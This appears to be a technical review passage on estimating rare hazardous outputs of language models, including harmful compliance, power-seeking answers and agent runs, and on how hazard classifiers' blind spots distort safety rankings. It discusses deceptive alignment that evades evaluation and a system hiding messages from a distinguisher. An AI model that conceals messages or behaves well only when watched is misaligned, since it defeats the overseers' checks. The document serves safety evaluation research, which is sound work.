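The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. To forecast the share of prompts above a probability threshold, they instead used the probability of a single keyword in that sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not had safety training.

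The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
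| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

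The method's forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. A developer may prefer overestimates to underestimates, but frequent overestimates can cause false alarms.

A second set of experiments used ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They then measured how likely each prompt was to make the same model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions or used similar summaries, the two methods had similar errors. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from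 what a model does when it can act freely.

#### Repeated sampling instead of token probabilities

The probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate, but it excludes every other wording of the same hazardous answer. Calculating it also requires token probabilities, which many providers do not disclose. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku using only its responses. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt and took q to be the share that contained a keyword for the substance. If fewer than ten prompts for a substance produced the keyword, they sampled 500 responses per prompt.

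The line still fitted many of the substances reasonably well. Forecasts for the worst of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when using the highest value in the test as the forecast. When the worst prompt in the test had a probability below one half and the worst later prompt had a probability above one half, the method predicted the rise above one half 75 percent of the time.

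These smaller errors come from an easier task. With 100 responses per prompt, the lowest estimate above zero is 1 percent, so the fit covers only prompts that produce the keyword fairly often. Choosing the ten highest estimates also favours prompts whose estimates were high by chance. If all 1,000 prompts had a true probability of 1 percent, three or four would produce the keyword at least five times in 100 responses, and fitting this noise could falsely indicate a dangerous tail.

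An evaluator can reduce the computation needed by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst, or by replacing counting with a more efficient estimator for each prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests GA-AMLS as the estimator, and Angell and colleagues suggest their own, which uses importance sampling.

Even with accurate values of q, the forecast applies only if later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. They suggest the method could extend to billions of prompts, which is plausible if the line continues, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

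#### A forecast without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues (2026) also forecast the risk from unseen prompts, but they do not fit a line. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts for which q is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one test prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, the forecast chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it is 63 percent. If none does, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. That forecast can be far too low, because by the rule of three, 1,000 test prompts with none above τ are compatible with a true share of 0.3 percent, which would give a 95 percent chance of at least one among the next 1,000. Unlike Jones and colleagues' method, this one therefore cannot forecast a prompt more dangerous than any in the test.

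To test the forecast, Angell and colleagues used 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 prompts in all. They put a random 30 percent in the test set and used it to forecast the risk from the other 70 percent. The forecasts closely followed the observed risk at several thresholds. However, they extended only from about 2,300 prompts to 5,400, and the random split put rewrites of practically every request in both sets. The result shows that the method works for new wordings of known requests, but it is little evidence about new kinds of request. Forecasting for new wordings is still useful because rewording can change q by several orders of magnitude.

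### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, estimates the hazard rate for a single prompt. It requires a less safe variant of the model that produces the hazard often. The evaluator mixes the two models in different proportions, measures the hazard rate where it is high enough to measure directly, and extrapolates the trend to the original model.

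The mixing applies to logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. At each token, the mixed model uses

mixed logit = α × (original model's logit) + (1 − α) × (variant's logit).

At α = 0 the mixed model is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the original. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, generating ten responses at each value, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
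2. Work back towards the original, generating up to 100 responses at each value of α, and stop when none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the mixed model complies 40 percent of the time at α = 0.4, 10 percent at 0.5 and 2.5 percent at 0.6. The rate falls by a factor of four with each step of 0.1, so extending the line to α = 1 gives 2.5 percent divided by 4⁴, or about one in 10,000. Small errors in the slope can change this estimate severalfold. If the line still passed through 10 percent at 0.5 but the true factor were three, the rate at α = 1 would be about four in 10,000. With a factor of five, it would be about three in 100,000.

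A straight line is plausible because, before the model rescales its token probabilities to add up to one, the log probability of any fixed text changes linearly with α. But the rescaling adds a correction at every token, and the compliance rate combines many texts. The straight line is therefore an empirical observation that may not hold elsewhere.

#### Ranking prompts with fewer responses

They tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. As a reference, they generated 100,000 responses to each request from the original model. The test covered requests that the model never complied with in 100 responses. Each method had to separate the requests with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those with none.

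The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Logit Path Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer responses than counting to reach the same AUROC. It did better than importance sampling with the variant as the proposal.

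AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the requests most likely to produce a rare failure, and doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. The two groups are also imperfect, because a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of producing no compliant response in 100,000 samples and landing in the group with none.

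#### When the two models fail in different ways

The method can underestimate the rate of hazardous outputs if the variant rarely produces the original model's most common failures. Suppose the original gives hazardous answers of type A once per million responses and of type B ten times per million. The variant gives type A often but almost never gives type B. As the evaluator mixes in more of the variant, type A becomes common and determines the slope. The extended line gives a rate of about one per million, while the true total is 11 per million.

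The critic who raised this objection proposed a different way of mixing that limits how much more probable any token can be than under the original model. With a limit of 1.05 per token, no kind of 100-token response can be more than 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, times as probable as under the original. If the limited mixture had a hazard rate of 1 percent, the original's rate would have to be at least about one in 13,000. This is only a lower bound, but it doesn't assume a straight line. The bound becomes useless for long responses, since the same limit over 1,000 tokens allows a factor of more than 10²¹.

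### Severe behaviour seen only through text

A company's chat interface usually provides neither logits nor a less safe variant of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap is a form of splitting, so it runs until the event itself occurs rather than extending a fitted trend.

RareTrap first requires a distribution of prompts that it can change gradually. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the token vectors of a second, openly available language model. Small changes to the numbers leave the prompt unchanged or replace some of its tokens. The tested model answers each prompt, and a score measures how severe its behaviour is.

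The paper studies responses that are extremely long and responses that repeat themselves almost completely. Suppose the event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap sends 1,000 prompts and then works like Webb and colleagues' method, keeping the 100 with the longest responses and changing their underlying numbers to produce a new set of 1,000. It stops when at least a tenth of a set reaches 20,000 tokens. If that happens after three rounds of selection and 23 percent of the final set qualifies, the estimate is

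0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The experiments covered ten open models and two commercial ones. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting, it was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The Claude estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response on average.

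The researchers checked RareTrap against ordinary counting in four cases, running it five times in each. In each case, the average estimate fell within the 95 percent interval from counting. They claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities these checks covered, and note that tied scores can bias the result. The formula also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, but the commercial models' responses are partly random, so a prompt may survive a round because of one unusually long answer.

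The estimates also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. When the researchers took the token vectors from a different model, the estimated probability of an overlong response from one Nemotron model fell from 55 percent to 0.9 percent. The paper therefore describes its results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

Response length suits this method because it can take many intermediate values. An evaluator estimating the rate of harmful instructions would need a similarly graded score and a distribution of realistic prompts, neither of which the paper tests.

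### A separate mechanism outside the observed range

A trend can fit the observed rates well and still miss a hazard with a different cause. In the Logit Path Extrapolation example, the compliance rate fell from 40 to 2.5 percent, and the line predicted a rate of one in 10,000 for the original model (α = 1). Suppose a second mechanism also produces a hazard in one response in 1,000, whatever the mixture. It would raise the rate at α = 0.6 from 2.5 to about 2.6 percent, a change too small to detect with 100 responses, but it would make the true rate at α = 1 11 times the prediction.

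Forecasts over prompts have the same weakness. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always triggers a hazard, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9 percent chance of missing it. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from other prompts and contain no information about the phrase. Fitting a better curve or estimating q more precisely for each tested prompt would not help.

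An estimate based on internals could in principle detect such a mechanism, because the model's weights must contain it. Wu and Hilton discuss this case as deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. They propose estimating the probability of catastrophe over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some weight to any input the model might receive in use. But QLD estimates from activations recorded on ordinary samples. If the mechanism is inactive in all of those samples, recombining their activations may not reveal it.

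An evaluator can partly check an extrapolation by sampling directly from the original model. If about 3,000 responses contain no hazard, the evaluator can rule out the second mechanism in the mixing example at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a mechanism that acts once in 100,000 responses would take about 300,000 such responses, so the extrapolation would then save very little sampling.

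## What token probabilities add for language models

An evaluator who can read a language model's token probabilities can calculate importance weights exactly, without a ratio classifier or a fitted trend. The estimated frequency of hazardous outputs may still be imprecise, because the weights of long texts can vary enormously.

Let p be the target, the model under test, and q the proposal. The proposal writes a text x in response to a prompt c. The evaluator then runs the target over the finished text to find the probability it would have given each token. The importance weight is the product of the token ratios:

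w(x) = [p(x₁ | c)/q(x₁ | c)] × [p(x₂ | c, x₁)/q(x₂ | c, x₁)] × …

The extra run takes little time, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing text in one pass but must generate new ones one at a time. Both sets of probabilities must include any sampling adjustments. If the proposal's sampler discards unlikely tokens that the target can still produce, the support condition fails and the estimate will tend to be too low.

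Small differences compound over a long text. If the ratio is 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

If the ratio is 1/1.05 at every token of another hazardous answer, that answer's weight is about 1/17,000. The two weights differ by a factor of 300 million, although the two models' probabilities for any token differ by no more than 5 percent. Differences that vary in direction have a much smaller effect. If each ratio were 1.05 or 1/1.05 at random, the product for 200 tokens would typically be between 1/2 and 2. A good proposal therefore must not consistently favour some hazardous answers over others.

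### Less safe variants of the target

Angell and colleagues use less safe variants of the target model as proposals. A variant should give the same kinds of harmful answers as the target, only much more often. Each variant has an adjustable strength, and raising it makes harmful answers more common but moves the variant further from the target, so the importance weights vary more. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the target.

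The first mixes the two models at every token, using the probability

α × (target's probability) + (1 − α) × (variant's probability).

Mixing by token ensures that the proposal can produce anything the target can, but it limits the weights far less than the defensive mixture described by Owen, which mixes whole outputs. With α = 0.1, a defensive mixture keeps the weight of each output below 10. Mixing by token only keeps each token's ratio below 10, so the weight of a 200-token answer can be as high as 10²⁰⁰.

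The other setting switches back to the target after a set number of tokens. Every later ratio is 1, so only the opening affects the weight. With a ratio of 1.05 per token and a switch after 20 tokens, the weight is 2.7 instead of 17,000. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the answer will be harmful. If the hazard depends on a later choice, the proposal will produce few hazards, because the target generates those later tokens and rarely produces a hazard.

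Angell and colleagues choose the three settings with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers using many random combinations of settings, label them, and weight the harmful ones back to the target. They then select the combination that minimises

−average of [w(x) × h(x) × log q(x)],

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This favours proposals that give high probability to the harmful answers the target is most likely to produce. Comparing combinations requires only rescoring the existing answers. They used a tenth of the requests to make this choice for each target model, then applied the same settings to every request.

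#### Agreement with counting

Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with a count from 10,000 ordinary ones for each of the 313 harmful requests in their repeated-sampling experiment. The two agreed for most requests. They report that weighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95 percent of the time.

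They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each behaviour. Weighting was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

The reference counts are too imprecise to confirm the accuracy of the lowest estimates. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains one harmful answer on average. The main comparison also left out requests with a count of zero, so a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 could be included only if its measured rate was at least ten times too high. A perfect estimator would have appeared to underestimate the rate for such a request.

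Some estimates were far too low to check by counting. The estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4 and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewording of the same request. The lower estimate may be right, or the proposal may have missed the harmful wordings that Phi-4 is most likely to use. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, the weighted estimator varied more than an ordinary count would have, so weighting does not always improve on counting.

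### Training a proposal

Yang and colleagues train a separate proposal for each event, using a method they call Iterative Unalignment. The relative variance of an estimate from N samples is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's outputs in which the event occurs. D measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the different outputs that count as the event. It is zero if the proposal has multiplied them all by the same factor.

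A good proposal has to keep D low as well as make the event common. Suppose the event occurs in 30 percent of the proposal's outputs. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent then takes about 230 samples if D is zero, but about 3,600 if D is 10.

Before training, the event is so rare that its yes-or-no label gives almost no guidance. Yang and colleagues therefore train the proposal to increase a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. They also penalise differences between the proposal's token probabilities and the target's, strengthening the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a set level. After training, the evaluator draws new samples from the proposal and applies the exact importance weights, so a poor surrogate increases the variance without biasing the estimate.

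The surrogate can still cause the estimate to miss part of the hazard. If it gives a low score to one kind of hazardous output, training may make that kind even rarer in the proposal's outputs. Yang and colleagues note that the penalty cannot recover outputs that the surrogate systematically neglects. The effective sample size may still look good, as in the earlier example of a proposal that missed one kind of hazard.

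#### Reference rates without counting the event

In most of the test events, one chosen token appeared anywhere in a short text. Token probabilities let the evaluator estimate the rates of these events very precisely. For each ordinary text from the target, the evaluator adds up the chosen token's probability at every position, stopping once the token appears. On average, these sums equal the event's rate exactly.

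For example, if the chosen token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions, the text contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the average even though the token doesn't appear. Yang and colleagues used about a million texts to measure a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74 percent. Getting the same precision by counting would take more than four trillion texts.

This shortcut works because a single token completes the event, and the model computes that token's probability before sampling it. A harmful answer usually has no such token, so the method can't provide equally good reference rates for the hazards that evaluators care about.

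#### Gains over counting

The tests covered 319 events, with rates as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. The table gives some of the GPT-2 results. It shows how many samples each method needed for 95 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column includes the computation for training:

| Event | Rate | Samples for counting | Samples after training | Gain in computing time |
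|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| One rare token in 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |

The first two rows are averages over ten events each. For rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average gain in computing time was more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. Training one proposal on GPT-2 takes about as long as generating 46,000 ordinary texts, so the method is wasteful for common events.

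With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged about 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 15 in either direction. If the estimate were one in 100 million, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 in 10 billion to 15 in 100 million. That precision may still be enough to decide whether a risk deserves more attention.

These events are much simpler than harmful answers. The texts were at most 50 tokens long, and the surrogates for the token events came directly from the chosen tokens' probabilities. The gains were smaller when the event required several tokens. For single rare tokens in texts of the same length, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2. Another test used a classifier that labeled texts as profane or not by summing a score for each token. This is closer to a real hazard, but the rarest event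 in that test had a rate of about 6 in 100,000, so it provides little evidence about rates near one in a billion.

### A Markov chain that uses only completions

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, show that an evaluator can bias the sampling without seeing any token probabilities. Their method repeatedly edits one text. At each step, it cuts the text at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. If s measures how close a text is to the event, the method accepts the new version with probability

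min(1, e^{β(s_new − s_old)}).

It always accepts a higher score and sometimes accepts a lower one. Raising β makes lower scores harder to accept. The general formula for such chains also contains the model's probabilities for the old and new endings, but these cancel because the model itself wrote the new ending. (If the length can change, the formula also includes the ratio of the two lengths.)

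After enough steps, the chain produces each text x with probability p(x)e^{βs(x)}/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The importance weight is therefore Ze^{−βs(x)}. Z is unknown, but Dorman and colleagues estimate it by combining chains at several values of β with ordinary samples.

Researchers tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often its text was unusually hard to read. With a similar number of generated tokens, the method could estimate the frequency of much rarer readability scores than counting could. The researchers had no independent reference for the rarest scores. Doubling the number of steps changed a few of those estimates by nearly their full value, so the researchers think the estimates are probably right only to the nearest power of ten.

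Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own on five single-token events:

| Reference rate | Markov chain | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | No events found | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | No events found | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | No events found | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The Markov chain had 38 percent more computing time than Iterative Unalignment, including the time the latter spent on training. But Yang and colleagues used the same untuned values of β for every event. In the two cases where the chain found the event, it had made the event only about two and six times as common, respectively, as in ordinary sampling. A stronger bias might have found the other events, although the chain could then have become stuck on a few texts. The method failed with these settings, and the usual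 checks for whether a chain has settled down did not reveal the failure.

### Agents in a shared environment

An agent's complete run has an intractable density because nobody knows the probabilities of the environment's replies. The importance weight doesn't need them. Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t, oₜ the environment's reply and hₜ everything that happened before the action. The density of the run under the target is the product over all steps of

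p(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where E is the environment's probability for its reply. The proposal's density has q in place of p and the same E. Dividing one by the other leaves

w = [p(a₁ | h₁)/q(a₁ | h₁)] × [p(a₂ | h₂)/q(a₂ | h₂)] × …

Each factor is itself a product of token ratios, one for each token the agent wrote at that step. Angell and colleagues propose the same weight for conversations between the model and a simulated user, but they have not tested it.

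The cancellation requires the environment to respond the same way to both agents when they have the same history. It fails if a website blocks the proposal's account but not the target's. It can also fail if one run changes the conditions for the next, as when an agent in the AISI exercise left instructions that later agents used, so the evaluator should reset the environment between runs.

A proposal that often takes harmful actions also has to run in a simulation, so the weights give the target's hazard rate in that simulation. To convert this to a real-world rate, the evaluator would need to know how probable each reply was in both the simulation and the real world, because those probabilities no longer cancel.

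Longer runs increase the variance. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens and the average squared ratio is 1.001 per token. If the ratios are independent, the average squared weight is 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, and the effective sample size falls by that factor. Using the proposal for only a few decisions and the target for the rest would reduce the variance, provided the evaluator knows which decisions matter. Yang and colleagues cite agents as a reason for their work but do not test any.

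### Hidden reasoning

For a model that writes reasoning z before an answer a, the evaluator can calculate the weight of the two together:

w(z, a) = [p(z | c)/q(z | c)] × [p(a | c, z)/q(a | c, z)].

The average of this weight over all the proposal's responses, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the hazard rate. This holds even if the hazard classifier reads only the answer, because each sample includes one reasoning text and averaging over samples replaces the sum over all possible reasoning texts. Angell and colleagues also suggest this extension, but they tested only models that answer without separate reasoning.

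The weight of the answer alone is the ratio of two intractable sums over every possible reasoning text:

w(a) = [Σ p(z | c)p(a | c, z)]/[Σ q(z | c)q(a | c, z)].

Token probabilities for the visible answer do not replace this weight, because they depend on the particular reasoning that came before.

Suppose a certain line of reasoning always leads to a hazardous answer, and no other reasoning does. The target follows it once in a million responses and the proposal follows it half the time. The joint weight is 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is

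0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = one in a million,

which is correct. If both models write the same answer with the same probabilities once they have followed that reasoning, the ratio for the answer's tokens is 1. An evaluator who used only those tokens would estimate a hazard rate of 50 percent, half a million times too high.

The joint weight also varies more than the weight of the answer alone, because different reasoning texts can lead to the same answer. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer therefore has the same variance problem as an agent on a long run.

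### What developers and outside evaluators can measure

Every method in the table also needs a hazard classifier:

| Method | What the evaluator needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Counting | Complete responses |
| Dorman's Markov chain | New endings for partial responses |
| Weighted Ensemble | New endings for partial responses, plus activations for the best results so far |
| Less safe variants | Token probabilities for any supplied text, and weights that the evaluator can use to make a variant |
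| Iterative Unalignment | Token probabilities for any supplied text, and weights that the evaluator can train |

The Markov chain and Weighted Ensemble also need a graded score that separates promising texts from unpromising ones. Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful answers to choose its settings. Iterative Unalignment needs no examples of the event, but it does need a differentiable surrogate. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly, because harmful examples would have been very hard to find at the rates they studied.

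A developer has all the access in the table. An outsider with a text-only interface can't calculate exact importance weights because they don't know the target's probability for each text, even if they have a good proposal and know its probabilities. An interface that reports token probabilities only for the target's own responses isn't enough either, since the outsider has to score texts sampled from the proposal. The outsider also can't use Logit Path Extrapolation, which needs logits.

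Dorman and colleagues say that their basic method works through standard interfaces, but both it and splitting require an interface that continues partial responses faithfully. Without one, an outsider may be limited to methods that use complete responses, such as counting and extrapolation from repeated samples.

For harmful answers, the measured advantage of token probabilities is fairly modest so far. If weighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, an outsider can match a developer who draws 500 or 1,000 responses by drawing 10,000. At a rate of one in a million, the outsider would again need about 100 million responses. The developer might need far fewer, but a reduction at such low rates has been confirmed only for the artificial events.

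An outsider has the advantage of testing the whole product, whereas a developer who estimates the rate for the bare model has to account for hidden instructions and output filters separately. If a filter just blocks some finished answers, the developer can count an answer as hazardous only if it passes the filter. If the product makes the model try again after a blocked answer, the calculation also has to include the retries.

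Outsiders can't verify a very low rate that a developer has estimated by importance weighting. If the developer published the sampled texts, others could check the labels but would have to trust the developer's token probabilities. A provider could allow more checking without releasing the model by returning the total log probability of any text an evaluator submits. For a reasoning model, that text would have to include the reasoning. The evaluator would still need a suitable proposal distribution to sample from. If the evaluator used another company's open model for this, it might phrase hazardous answers so differently that a few enormous weights would dominate the estimate.

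## How classifier blind spots change the ranking of generators

Evaluators often want to know which of two generators is safer, rather than the exact hazard rate of either. A less accurate hazard classifier can be enough for this if its errors affect both generators equally, because such errors don't change the ranking. But classifiers have blind spots, which are kinds of output they systematically mislabel. If one generator produces those outputs more often than the other, the ranking can be reversed.

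Suppose people check every flagged output and discard the false alarms. The measured rate is then the true hazard rate times the classifier's sensitivity, or sπ. If generator A is truly worse than generator B, A still looks safer whenever s_A π_A is smaller than s_B π_B, which means

π_A/π_B < s_B/s_A.

For example, let A's hazard rate be 2 in 10,000 and B's 1 in 10,000, and let the classifier catch 40 percent of A's hazards and 95 percent of B's. A is twice as hazardous, but the classifier is 2.4 times as sensitive to B's hazards. The measured rates are

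A: 0.4 × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.8 × 10⁻⁴,

B: 0.95 × (1 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.95 × 10⁻⁴,

so A ranks as the safer generator. Drawing more outputs only makes the mistake look more certain. With ten million outputs from each, people would confirm about 800 hazards from A and 950 from B, a difference of 3.6 standard errors in the wrong direction.

The sensitivities can differ this much even if the classifier ignores which generator produced an output. Suppose it catches 95 percent of hazards in plain language and none of those in code words. If 58 percent of A's hazards and none of B's use code words, its sensitivity is about 0.4 for A and 0.95 for B.

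Large differences in the true rates are harder to reverse. If A produces hazardous outputs ten times as often as B, the classifier has to be more than ten times as sensitive to B's hazards as to A's before the order changes. If it is more sensitive to A's hazards, the order can't change, apart from sampling error.

This protection disappears if nobody checks the flagged outputs. For rare hazards, each measured rate is then close to sπ + f, where f is the false-positive rate, so any difference in false-positive rates adds directly to the gap between measured rates. Even with perfect sensitivity, B would look worse than A if its false-positive rate exceeded A's by more than one in 10,000.

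### Filtering and measuring with the same classifier

A developer can create a blind spot by using the same classifier to filter a generator and then to measure it. Suppose A produces hazards at a rate of one in 10,000, and the developer blocks every output flagged by a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95. The filter removes 95 percent of the hazards and leaves a rate of 5 in a million. When the developer runs the same classifier on the remaining outputs, it flags nothing, because the filter has already removed everything the classifier would flag.

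Suppose generator A has a filter and a true hazard rate of 5 in a million, but the classifier detects none of the hazards that pass the filter, so A's measured rate is zero. Generator B has no filter and a true rate of 2 in a million. The classifier detects 95 percent of B's hazards, so B's measured rate is 1.9 in a million. A therefore ranks as safer than B, although it produces hazardous outputs 2.5 times as often.

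The filter worked well, since it made A 20 times safer. But the classifier's sensitivity to A's remaining hazards is zero, so s_B/s_A is infinite and no gap in the true rates is large enough to protect the ranking. Human review of the flags doesn't help when there are no flags. (A language-model judge whose answers vary from one reading to the next would flag a few of the remaining hazards, so its measured rate would be very low rather than zero.)

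Developers can cause a milder version of this problem by using the classifier to select training data, to reward the model during training or to pick the safest of several versions. Each use favours outputs the classifier accepts, including hazardous ones in its blind spots. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of story filters by having people label the outputs.

### Differences that a discriminator cannot detect

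Soon after GANs appeared, *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an AI alignment article on the website Arbital, raised a similar concern about training. It considers a system that learns to imitate people by fooling a distinguisher, a second system that tries to tell its answers from theirs. Suppose people always answer with photos of cat drawings. The system could learn to hide messages in the photos it sends. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, it can't penalise them, and a ranking based on its scores would place this system level with one that hides nothing. A ratio classifier similarly misses a hazard that its features leave out.

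Arbital's related article *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the hope that the distinguisher will discourage catastrophic actions, because a person would almost never take one and so taking one would reveal that a machine had chosen it. The article says this requires a distinguisher intelligent enough to recognise catastrophic consequences, which is the ability in question.

The first article also describes an alternative called retrodiction. The system outputs a probability distribution, and its score is the log probability that this distribution gives to the person's actual answer. Hiding messages lowers the score, because probability assigned to altered drawings is no longer available for genuine ones. For a rare hazard, however, the reduction is tiny. A system that hides a message in one output in 10,000 and otherwise matches people perfectly loses only about 0.0001 nats per answer,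 far less than the ordinary differences between models. Retrodiction also needs a density that someone can compute or at least bound.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that a GAN's discriminator can also overlook missing variety. If a generator only repeats a fixed random sample of about p/ε² real images (ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor), no discriminator with p parameters can give its output and the full range of real images average scores more than ε apart. There are too few distinct discriminators of that size for any to exploit the gaps in the sample. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, a sample of about 100 million images would be enough.

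Even a discriminator of unlimited size gives too coarse a score for a rare hazard. If two generators differ only in that one produces a hazard once in 10,000 outputs, any discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1 will give them average scores that differ by at most 0.0001.

Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for this effect in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* by applying their duplicate test to GANs with increasingly large discriminators. Variety grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory would predict, though they call the experiment crude. Size was not the only influence. A standard GAN tended to repeat a face within batches of about 400, while another type, with a discriminator of about the same size, needed batches of 1,000.

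### Image rankings that follow the scoring network

Researchers usually rank image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a network called Inception-V3, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. They then fit a normal distribution to each set and measure the distance between the two distributions. A lower FID is better. Inception-V3 learned to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset, so its numbers mostly reflect features that help with that task.

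ImageNet has no category for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that FID on face images was most sensitive to objects outside the face, such as seat belts and bow ties. They then took the outputs of one face generator and selected images so that Inception-V3's top categories appeared as often as they did among real photographs. The generator itself did not change. They recalculated the distance with Inception-V3 and three other networks:

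| Network used for scoring | Random images | Selected images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet categories | 5.30 | 4.70 | −11.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 5.59 | −8.5% |
| SwAV, trained without those categories | 1.42 | 1.41 | −0.7% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.74 | −0.7% |

This is much like using the same classifier to filter and to measure. Selecting images with Inception-V3 improved their Inception-V3 score, but their scores from the last two networks barely improved. A second network that had learned the same categories was little help, since the ResNet-50 score showed most of the same false gain.

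The problem also affected a comparison between two generators, FastGAN and StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that a FastGAN whose discriminator was pretrained on ImageNet had an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people judged FastGAN's images to be worse.

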